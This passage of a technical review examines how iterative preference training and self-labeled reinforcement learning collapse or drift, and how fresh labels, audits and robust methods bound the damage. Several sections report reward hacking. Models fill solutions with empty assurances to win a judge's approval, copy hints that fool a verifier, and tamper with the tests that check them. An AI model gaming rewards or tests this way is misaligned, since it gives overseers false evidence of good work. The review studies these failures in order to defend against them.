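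The time to collapse varied greatly between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Another 1.5B Qwen model, fine-tuned on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as an easy test of which models are worth training, since it needs no answer key, though calculating their exact measure does require one.

 

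Larger models broke down sooner in the same study. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became unstable before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues suspect that larger models fit noisy rewards faster. All of these models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not extend to the largest models.

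Rahman and colleagues looked for the cause in how models reason before this training begins. They used an AI judge to check whether the reasoning in a response supported its final answer. On math problems, the Llama model often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them, and it gained little from majority voting. The Qwen models' reasoning supported their answers more often, but only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains from majority voting.

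They then tried to repair a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before training it on its own labels. After fine-tuning on 43,500 math problems with full worked solutions, the model could improve under majority voting, and it improved more when they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work, even after the extra pretraining. What the model learned beforehand therefore made a large difference. These runs show that the gains can last longer, but they don't establish that the gains can continue indefinitely.

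Label accuracy can also recover during self-labeled training if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had the models check their own solutions step by step. Around step 200, the labels became less accurate as the models learned to produce wrong answers that passed their own checks. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. This depended on the judge following instructions well. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

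### What carries over to preference optimization

The arithmetic of majority voting also applies to DPO if responses with the most common answer are the winners and responses with other answers are the losers. When every response gives the same answer, neither method can learn, because reinforcement learning has no differences in reward and DPO has no pairs. Training therefore does not change a model that always gives the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

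The speed of collapse is harder to generalize to DPO loops, because these experiments recalculated the labels at every step, hundreds of times, whereas many DPO loops relabel only three or four times. A DPO loop with very short rounds, like the one used for Apertus, would be more comparable if the model did the labeling instead of an outside judge. Frequent relabeling gives a shortcut more chances to reinforce itself, and the stability of training with frozen labels suggests that this matters.

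The collapse may also take a different form in conversation. A model can give the same number as its final answer to every math problem, but since no single essay suits every prompt, a conversational model might instead settle into a stock opening or a uniformly flattering tone. He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis, so the closest evidence for DPO is still the plain loop in the CREAM experiments, whose losses grew each round without any reported collapse to one answer.

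### Judges that favor their own writing

As Lambert notes, AI judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own. This bias can distort a training loop that compares answers from different models, but it partly cancels when a model compares two of its own answers, because both benefit. The model still prefers the more typical of the two. Rewarding an answer's log-probability applies only that preference, and the earlier calculation showed how quickly this can make a model's most likely answer dominate its outputs.

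Judges that follow a scoring prompt may have a much weaker version of this bias. Measuring it in a single round can't show whether it grows, and none of the studies of self-labeled loops described here measured it from one round to the next. Kim and colleagues come closest, because they counted the characters in answers. Their self-labeled loop ended with longer answers than the loop with a frozen reward model, but a growing preference for the model's own style is only one possible explanation.

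## Whether correct labels keep entering the loop

A self-labeled loop takes in no new information about what people want after it starts. Other loops keep getting new information because people or an outside judge label the model's latest answers. These labels can move the model back toward people's true preferences, but only to the extent that the labels are correct, and only on points where the compared answers differ.

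### Retraining on data that a verifier accepts

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out where a loop ends up if an outside verifier screens its training data in every round. They study linear regression, where outcomes follow $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$, the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the model estimates $\theta^\star$. A small set of real data gives the first estimate. In each later round, the current estimate generates synthetic outcomes, the verifier discards some of them, and least squares fits the next estimate to the rest.

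The verifier has an estimate of its own, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \;\le\; r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

A smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$, which Yi and colleagues assume is at most $r$.

One round trades variance for bias. Discarding implausible points removes some of the error that the first estimate picked up from its small sample, but it also pulls the new estimate toward $\theta_c$. If the verifier is accurate and there are plenty of synthetic points, the new estimate is better than the old one. Over many rounds, the pull wins. If $D_k$ is the expected squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the estimate after round $k$, then

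$$D_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k} D_0 \;+\; p\,\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}}$$

Here $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $p$ is the number of coefficients, and $n_{k-i}$ is the number of accepted points per coefficient in round $k-i$. The first term is the influence of the starting estimate, which shrinks geometrically. The second is sampling noise. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, this noise vanishes and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. The bound does not include the true value $\theta^\star$.

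In an example with one coefficient, the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.5 and the model's first estimate is −1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, the verifier accepts anything within 2 of its own estimate, and synthetic data are unlimited.

| After round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
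| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model is almost exactly right after three rounds and then gets worse. A stricter verifier would bring it to the same endpoint sooner. Near the end, each round leaves about 77% of the remaining distance to that endpoint, but would leave 29% if the verifier accepted only points within 1 of its estimate.

Yi and colleagues distinguish three regimes. With an unbiased verifier, the estimate converges to the truth, though even a perfect verifier with unlimited data needs many rounds. With a mildly biased verifier, early gains level off or reverse, as in the table. With a strongly biased one, the model ends up worse than it started. Whether a bias counts as strong depends on the starting model. In the long run, the verifier in the example reduces an initial error of 1 to 0.5, but it would raise an initial error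 of 0.3 to 0.5.

They also tested the idea on an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a discriminator kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real. The generator's Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With discriminators trained on less real data, the gains stopped early or reversed. A small language model that summarized news articles also improved for several rounds and then leveled off. The verifier and the final evaluation both scored summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries, so the results couldn't have shown whether the verifier was biased.

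The convergence result carries over to preference training only in part. The regression verifier rejects values that are too high as well as values that are too low, so the model has somewhere in the middle to settle. A judge that always prefers the longer answer offers no such place. With just two kinds of answer, a verifier that accepts flawed answers at rate $a_f$ and sound ones at rate $a_s$ gives

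$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \log\frac{a_f}{a_s}$$

This is the moving-reference recursion again. If the verifier accepts 90% of flawed answers and 85% of sound ones, the odds of the flaw grow by 6% per round until nearly every answer has it. Yi and colleagues distinguish their goal, recovering the true parameters, from reward maximization, which judges a model by its score. In both settings, though, the good data that the model started from eventually stop mattering, and the outside judgments determine the final model.

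### Four rounds with a judge that is right by definition

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a loop that received correct labels in every round. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its scores counted as true quality. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model labeled them. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs, learned from those labels, and PPO then trained the policy against the small model for 6,000 steps.

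The labels were therefore correct by construction. Errors entered the loop only because the small reward model generalized badly from a limited number of comparisons. The experiment tests whether fresh labels can repair those errors, but not whether the loop still works when the labels are wrong.

Fresh labels fixed much of the problem. In the first round, the policy's true score dropped below zero once it had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted each round, the true score stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between judged and true reward remained after the fourth.

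Training the reward model on pooled labels from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest labels worked less well, as did using an equally small sample from all rounds. By the fourth round, the pool held four times as many labels as either alternative, so its advantage may come more from its size than from the old mistakes it covers. The small sample also included old comparisons, yet it did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Averaging reward models from different rounds helped little at first, but by the fourth round it came close to pooling when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

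The choice of starting weights mattered more. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round. When they continued from the latest policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same scheme for combining labels, a policy restarted each time improved in every round. Moving the starting weights only part of the way toward the latest policy produced steady improvement on average, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

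This comparison helps with a question that the restarts in Roe and colleagues' experiments left open, because a restart there changed both the weights and the reference policy. Wolf and colleagues set beta to only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats cost the policy just 0.02 points of reward. The choice of reference could hardly have mattered, which leaves the weights as the likelier cause. (The reference resets described earlier, which also continued from the latest weights, often helped, but with a far stronger penalty.)

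Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which after prolonged training had left the policy's answers too uniform for it to recover. Uniform answers also make correct labels less useful. If a share $p$ of a model's answers has a flaw, two random answers to the same prompt differ in that respect with probability $2p(1-p)$. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 500 differ when half the answers have the flaw, 180 when 90% do, 20 when 99% do and 2 when 99.9% do. Raters can vote against the flaw only in those pairs, so the same labeling budget does far more to correct a flaw before it has spread than afterward.

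The alternation is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues connect it to "performative prediction", the theory of predictions that change what they predict. In this theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from a policy optimized against it produces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point, but only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Optimization with PPO generally violates that condition, because a slight change in rewards can make a very different policy the best one.

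### Correct labels and a reward model that can't fit them

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this repair can fail even when every label is correct. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while it improves the policy, but in a loop the policy's answers are also the reward model's next training data. A policy that exploits a blind spot in the reward model fills that data with examples from the same region. If the reward model can't represent true quality there, retraining may reinforce the error.

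They derive the term that ordinary training leaves out. In a simplified version, where the reward model learns true scores $U(y)$ by squared error, the term added to the reward is proportional to

$$-\big(r_\phi(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2$$

The first factor is how much the reward model overrates an answer. The second is how strongly the answer's score responds to a change in the reward model's parameters $\phi$. The policy therefore loses reward for overrated answers, and the penalty is largest for those whose scores the next training step would correct most. True scores are unavailable in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the term from the change in an answer's score between the two latest versions of the reward model, because a score that has just dropped was probably too high.

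They tested the correction on an artificial problem with ten dimensions and a single sharp peak in true quality. The standard loop moved toward the peak and then drifted away, although it received correct scores throughout. The loop reached the peak when they added the correction, which they computed from true scores. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the peak, and a larger reward model substantially improved the standard loop even without the correction.

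The language-model test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model with only its last layer trained. A frozen Llama model supplied the "true" preferences over 500 iterations. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, a separate AI judge preferred the version corrected with true preferences to the standard version in 63.2% of non-tied comparisons. The version that estimated the correction was preferred to the standard one in 54.6%, with ties on 374 questions. The first version used the frozen model's preferences to choose answers as well as to train the reward model, so some of its advantage may come from receiving more correct information.

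### Better answers that carry the flaw

Honest raters can also teach a model a flaw they don't like. *Alignment Tampering* demonstrates this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to link a harmless quirk to the quality of its answers. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and kept mentioning AI, while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

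In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winner contained the keyword "AI", while in 0.12% only the loser did. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, since it preferred the answer without it in 79.4% of comparisons between otherwise similar answers. Human raters produced the same pattern as GPT-4.1. Across 993 prompts, only the better answer contained the keyword in 36.1% of cases, and only the worse one in 1.3%.

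A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Training the language model with either PPO or DPO then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. Answer quality also rose, so a developer tracking win rates would have judged the training successful.

Replacing the reward model didn't remove the effect. Four outside reward models all scored the keyword version lower in most matched pairs, yet when choosing the best of several samples they selected more answers with the keyword, because those answers tended to be better. Selection didn't favor the keyword when the two kinds of answer were about equally good, but when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised its share from 11.0% to 33.2%. In the earlier recursion, $s$ was the judge's error in favor of a flaw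 minus the loss in quality the flaw caused. Here $s$ is positive without any error by the judge, because the flaw occurs together with something that deserves a higher score.

*Alignment Tampering* then tried fresh labels as a remedy. After each round, the best-performing model answered 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 labeled the answers, and the new pairs joined the pool used to train the next reward model. PPO restarted from the initial model each time. Wolf and colleagues got their best results with this same combination of pooling and restarting.

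The keyword spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. Its growth slowed in the fourth round, and in the fifth the loop largely suppressed it. The composition of the pool changed as follows:

| Round | Pairs in pool | Keyword in winner only | Keyword in loser only | Keyword in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 41.2% | 0.12% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 28.5% | 0.08% | 34.4% |
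| 3 | 10,240 | 22.5% | 0.06% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.3% | 0.06% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.9% | 0.04% | 64.5% |

The number of pairs that favored the keyword increased from about 2,110 to about 2,590, although the paper interprets the falling percentages in the third column as a sign that the preference dataset is becoming less biased. No more than about eight pairs in the entire pool ever counted against the keyword. About 95% of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so most new labels no longer rewarded it, but GPT-4.1 almost never had the chance to penalize it by preferring a good answer without it.

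The suppression had a drawback, since quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. One possible reason is that the pool now consisted mostly of comparisons between good answers, which trained the reward model less well to tell the initial model's good answers from its bad ones.

Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. In the test described earlier, the share of pairs that tied the keyword to quality was zero, 3% or 5%. At 5%, selection favored the keyword about as strongly as with the original data. The share was more than three times as high in the fifth-round pool, yet the keyword barely spread. The two tests used different methods, PPO in one and picking the best of several samples in the other, and the rest of the pairs differed too.

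More robust reward models involved a similar tradeoff. With PPO, two of the three designs tested kept the keyword to fewer than 70% of answers, but their win rates against the initial model reached only 64% and 70%. The third design's win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword appeared in every answer.

As the paper acknowledges, it is unknown whether ordinary training links a flaw to quality this strongly. The planted link was extreme because the answers without the keyword were deliberately bad. A milder link could easily arise if, for example, a model's most careful answers also tend to be its most flattering.

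### What a judge's own record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that training logs can't show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. The result applies to a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones. If its verdicts are the same whether everything it accepts is correct or some of it is wrong, the model receives the same rewards, makes the same updates and writes the same answers in both cases. Any alarm computed from the logs therefore goes off equally often in both.

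The same reasoning limits what a developer can do without outside information. Two possible answer keys can differ on which accepted answers are wrong and still produce identical records. An update that makes errors rarer under one key then makes correct answers rarer under the other. Therefore, no rule based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Moya and colleagues point out that this includes regularization toward a reference policy. The result doesn't apply to a monitor that can check answers independently, because its checks would add new information about correctness.

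The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. Each training step then applies a correction that makes the errors found in the audits less likely, leaving out any part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

To test this, they trained a small Qwen2 model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the verifier's check. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

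The second result goes beyond their theorem, which requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the model still produces. Partial audits probably worked so well because a single trick, copying the hint, was an easy way to get answers accepted. Once an audit exposes copying in one answer, discouraging it there also discourages it in others. A judge with many unrelated blind spots might need many more audits.

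### How little ground truth is enough

In tests by Rahman and colleagues, some models tolerated a moderate share of wrong labels, but training usually failed when self-generated rewards replaced correct labels entirely. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how small the share of correct labels can be. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems by asking it whether each of its answers was correct and using the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward.

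At first, this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, raising accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Adding three frozen models from other families as judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because most of the judges also rewarded the same phrases.

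Rentschler and Roberts then included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. With 10% of problems anchored this way, accuracy remained stable through the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Only the judge saw the correct answers, so the model could not limit convincing wrong answers to the unanchored problems.

Such a small share can be enough partly because the reward is a logarithm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bluffing raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% on ordinary problems, a gain of about 0.1 in log-probability. On an anchored problem, where the judge can detect the error, a bluff gets a "Yes" probability of 0.1%, compared with 99% for a correct answer, a loss of 6.9. Bluffing then lowers the average reward once more than about 1.4% of problems are anchored. If the reward were the probability itself,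 the threshold would be about 8%, because the losses would be smaller relative to the gains. The 1% result may therefore not hold for DPO, which uses only the order of two answers.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reward hacking occasionally persisted on unlabeled problems even when the labeled ones gave reasonable signals. One attempted fix gave zero reward to any program shorter than four lines, but this sometimes led to zero reward for every program, and the model then collapsed anyway.

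A small share of bad data can be just as powerful. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the test that checked their solution. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering, the models learned to tamper, and the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Whether correct or bad data has more influence therefore depends not only on the share of each, but also on how much reward the flaw brings and whether the correct labels penalize it directly.

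Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed reward function written by a person. In each round, they train a policy on it and ask for preferences between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's. They then learn a correction to the reward that stays close to zero wherever the original function already ranked the two correctly. Where it ranked them incorrectly, they favor lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising the score of the better one. On simulated control tasks known for reward hacking, none of which involved language models, this needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

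Comparing against a reference helps only if the reference is a good answer without the flaw. For the model in *Alignment Tampering*, the initial policy would have been a poor reference. Its answers without the keyword were mostly bad, so honest raters would have kept preferring answers with it. The raters would have needed good answers without the keyword, written by another model or made by editing the model's own. GPT-4.1 preferred the keyword-free version in most matched pairs, which suggests that such comparisons would have produced labels against the keyword. For math problems, an answer key shows whether the answer is right, however the solution reads. Tone and flattery have no such key, so someone has to suspect the flaw before they can build pairs that expose it.

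## What guarantees against corrupted feedback cover

Even when nobody knows which labels are wrong, a developer can assume a limit on how many are. One branch of learning theory uses this assumption to prove bounds on how much a learner can lose. These bounds are directly relevant to compounding because they cover learners that use possibly wrong labels to decide what to compare next.

These theorems measure losses by regret, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learner's policy, summed over all comparisons. If $V$ is a policy's true average reward and the learner updates after each of $K$ comparisons, then

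$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_k)\big)$$

The learner's average loss shrinks toward zero when regret grows more slowly than $K$, but stays constant when regret grows in proportion to $K$.

The guarantees assume that an adversary flips at most $C$ labels, where $C$ is called the corruption budget. The adversary can be a saboteur or just a faulty judge. In the strictest version, the adversary sees both answers and the correct label before deciding whether to flip it.

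Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a bound of the usual form:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \widetilde{O}\Big(\frac{d}{\kappa}\,\big[\sqrt{K/\alpha} + C/\alpha\big]\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ is the slowest rate at which the preference probability changes with the reward gap. $\widetilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithms. The first term in the brackets comes from having a limited number of honest labels, and the second comes from corruption. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary average reward, while setting it to 0.1 counts only the worst tenth of a policy's outcomes. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second by 10, so corruption matters more to a developer who cares mainly about rare, bad outputs.

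The method builds on *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), where the learner sees a prompt, picks two answers and finds out only which one won. Di, He and Gu prove the same bound with $\alpha = 1$ and show that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

A flipped label does the most damage where the learner has few other comparisons to contradict it. Both methods therefore give such comparisons less weight. Let $z_k$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $k$. The learner's uncertainty about that comparison is

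$$u_k = \sqrt{z_k^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} z_k}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \lambda I + \kappa\sum_{i<k} w_i z_i z_i^\top$$

where the constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty is large if earlier comparisons reveal little about this feature difference. The learner then sets the weight, before it sees the label, to

$$w_k = \min\{1,\ \chi/u_k\}$$

so no label can have a weighted influence $w_k u_k$ greater than the threshold $\chi$.

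Suppose there is one feature, with $\lambda = 1$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\chi = 0.1$, and every comparison has $z = 1$. The first label gets a weight of 0.1, and new labels get full weight after about 900 comparisons. Twenty flipped labels can together shift the estimate by at most 2 on the scale the theorem uses, whereas the simplest bound without weights is 20.

The additive form of the regret bound follows in three steps:

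1. Since $C$ flips have a combined influence of at most $\chi C$, making $\chi$ proportional to $1/C$ keeps the learner's margin of error about as small as it would be with clean labels.
2. The loss from a comparison is at most proportional to this margin times $u_k$. Over the comparisons with full weight, these losses add up to the usual $\sqrt{K}$ term.
3. For the others, $w_k u_k = \chi$, so $u_k = w_k u_k^2/\chi$. However long the run, the sum of $w_k u_k^2$ stays below about $d/\kappa$ times a logarithm. The losses from these comparisons are therefore proportional to $1/\chi$, which is proportional to $C$.

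Without weights, the margin itself would need a term proportional to $C$, and multiplying that by $\sqrt{K}$ would give a much worse bound.

Ni and Lai tested the weights on a small artificial problem with 6,000 comparisons and 20 flipped labels. Under four kinds of attack, regret averaged between 2,603 and 2,700 with the weights and between 5,367 and 5,505 without them. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its confidence sets, the ranges that should contain the true reward, became unreliable. With 80 flipped labels, they missed the true reward in every run. The weights reduce the added regret that comes with having a guarantee, though on an easy problem a learner may have low regret without one.

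### When a fixed share of labels is wrong

A budget fixed in advance suits an attacker with limited resources, but a faulty judge keeps making mistakes for as long as training lasts. If a share $e$ of all labels is wrong, then $C = eK$. With $\alpha = 1$, dividing the bound by $K$ gives the average loss per comparison:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}(K)}{K} \;\lesssim\; \frac{d}{\kappa}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + e\right)$$

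With $d/\kappa = 1$, $e = 0.05$ and the hidden constants ignored, the bound on the average loss is 0.15 after 100 comparisons, 0.06 after 10,000 and 0.051 after a million. It levels off at an amount proportional to the share of wrong labels. The guarantee therefore allows harm to persist but not to keep growing, although losses could still cluster late in a run because the bound applies to their total.

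The level may be too high to be useful. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\kappa$ in the theorem by Di and colleagues is about 0.105. With 100 features, the corruption term then exceeds the largest possible loss once about 0.4% of labels are wrong.

Random label flips need not count toward the corruption budget, so the errors that do count are mainly systematic. If labels flip at a known rate $e$ below one half, the observed preference probability still rises with the reward gap, but less steeply. The theorem then applies with zero corruption and with $\kappa$ multiplied by $1-2e$. Flipping 20% of labels at random raises the statistical term by about two thirds, but the average loss still goes to zero.

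The learner also has to know $C$ in advance or guess an upper limit. If the true number of flips exceeds the guess, Di and colleagues guarantee only the trivial bound that regret grows no faster than $K$. A guess of $\sqrt{K}$ adds very little regret when the labels are clean, but it allows for flips in only 1% of labels in a run of 10,000 and 0.1% in a run of a million, so any constant share of wrong labels will exceed it if the run is long enough.

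### Judges that are slightly off

Flips are an awkward way to describe a judge that leans a little toward longer answers. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, instead count how far each judge's preference probabilities are from the correct ones. A judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers 52.5% of the time uses up 0.025 of its budget on each such comparison. With $M$ judges labeling every pair and a total deviation of at most $\omega$ for each judge, their algorithm's regret grows as

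$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

when the only thing to learn is the reward. More judges reduce the statistical term but not the term for bias. With four judges and 10,000 comparisons, the two are equal at $\omega = 50$, an average deviation of half a percentage point. Beyond that, hiring more judges with the same lean does little good.

They also prove, with a simple example, that no algorithm can avoid the $\omega$ term. One of two answers beats a reference answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$, and the other beats it half the time. All the judges choose labels by coin toss. Their probabilities are wrong by $\Delta$ when the learner writes the better answer and correct when it writes the other, so the total deviation is at most $K\Delta$, which can be set equal to $\omega$. Because the labels contain no information about which answer is better, the learner picks the worse one about half the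 time and loses about $\omega/2$ in total. If $\omega$ is a constant share of $K$, some average loss is unavoidable.

More worryingly, Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner that takes labels at face value has regret of at least order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of order $K$. With $\omega = eK$, the average loss is of order $e\sqrt{K}$, which increases with the length of the run. At an average deviation of 1%, it is about 0.1 after 100 comparisons and reaches its maximum of about 1 after 10,000. The worst-case problem is different for each length, so these figures don't show a single run getting steadily worse. But the reassuring conclusion about constant shares clearly depends on the algorithm, and standard iterative DPO treats uncertain comparisons the same as any others.

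### Guarantees for one stored dataset

Some guarantees for preference training cover a single dataset, collected before training starts. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker can change a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, including answers as well as labels. When the data are informative about every feature, their method alternates between selecting the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that best agree with the current reward and refitting the reward to them. The final policy's shortfall then grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker assumptions about coverage, the shortfall of other versions of the method grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. When 1% of the data are corrupted, these three factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants that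 depend on the problem.

Coverage is hard to achieve for language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two Gemma chat models of different sizes. Answers from one such model may be of very little use for predicting what another would write. Training in rounds eases this problem only while the model's own answers stay varied.

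*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a theorem about DPO itself, not about repeated rounds of training. It assumes that the model's log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from a normalizing term. If $v$ is the winner's features minus the loser's and $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label, the pair's gradient is $-\beta(1-q)v$. Swapping the label changes the gradient to $\beta q v$. The difference is always $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned, so before training begins a developer can calculate how much damage each possible flip could do.

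The simplest defense discards as many pairs as the attacker could have flipped, choosing those that could do the most damage, without trying to identify which were flipped. The trained model then provably stays within a fixed distance of the model that ordinary DPO would have produced from clean labels. This bound holds after any number of gradient steps, as long as training stays within a limited region around the reference policy.

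But those steps all use the same pairs and the same reference policy. If each round's corrupted labels shift the model's parameters by at most $D$, the exact solution with a moving reference allows a shift of up to $TD$ after $T$ rounds. A guarantee for each round therefore doesn't cover the whole loop.

### Repeated rounds with a KL penalty

The theory by Xiong and colleagues is much closer to iterative DPO, because it covers repeated rounds of training with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a fixed reference, the starting model. In each round, their algorithm refits the reward to all the labels collected so far and finds the best policy under that penalty. It also chooses a second policy whose answers differ from the first's where the reward is most uncertain, so that the next comparisons are informative.

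About $d\log d$ rounds are provably enough for at least one round's policy to come within a chosen tolerance of the best one, if each round is large enough. The total number of labels grows as $d^2$ divided by the square of the tolerance. The last policy isn't guaranteed to be within that tolerance, so the algorithm uses a validation set to choose among the policies.

This theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so it rules out compounding only for errors that come from having too few labels. It can still be applied to a frozen, biased judge by substituting the judge's reward for the true one. Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than $\delta$. Switching between them then changes any policy's average reward minus its KL penalty by at most $\delta$. The best policy under the judge's reward therefore scores within $2\delta$ of the best possible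 score under the true reward. This loss again persists but doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

Ye and colleagues extend the theory to preferences that no single reward can describe, such as those of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They seek a policy that no other policy beats once KL penalties are counted. Their theorems still assume that the preferences being learned are fixed and correct. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that regret in an online, KL-regularized setting can grow only logarithmically while protecting the privacy of the feedback. The noise added for privacy is a milder problem than labels that an adversary chooses to do harm.

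None of these results combines corrupted labels, a KL penalty and repeated rounds, and none covers a model that labels its own answers. A theorem covering these conditions may exist elsewhere, but the closest work from 2025 and 2026 does not provide one.

### Where iterative DPO departs from the assumptions

The online guarantees with a corruption budget assume more than a limited number of bad labels:

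| Assumption in the theorems | Common practice in iterative DPO |
|---|---|
| The reward belongs to a known class, often linear in known features | A neural network learns its own features, which change during training |
| The estimate draws on all past comparisons | Many loops train only on the latest batch |
| The learner seeks out answers whose reward is uncertain | The model samples its usual answers |
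| The learner updates after every comparison | One update phase may cover thousands of pairs |
| The total corruption has a limit that holds whatever the learner does | Nobody knows the judge's error on answers the model has yet to write |

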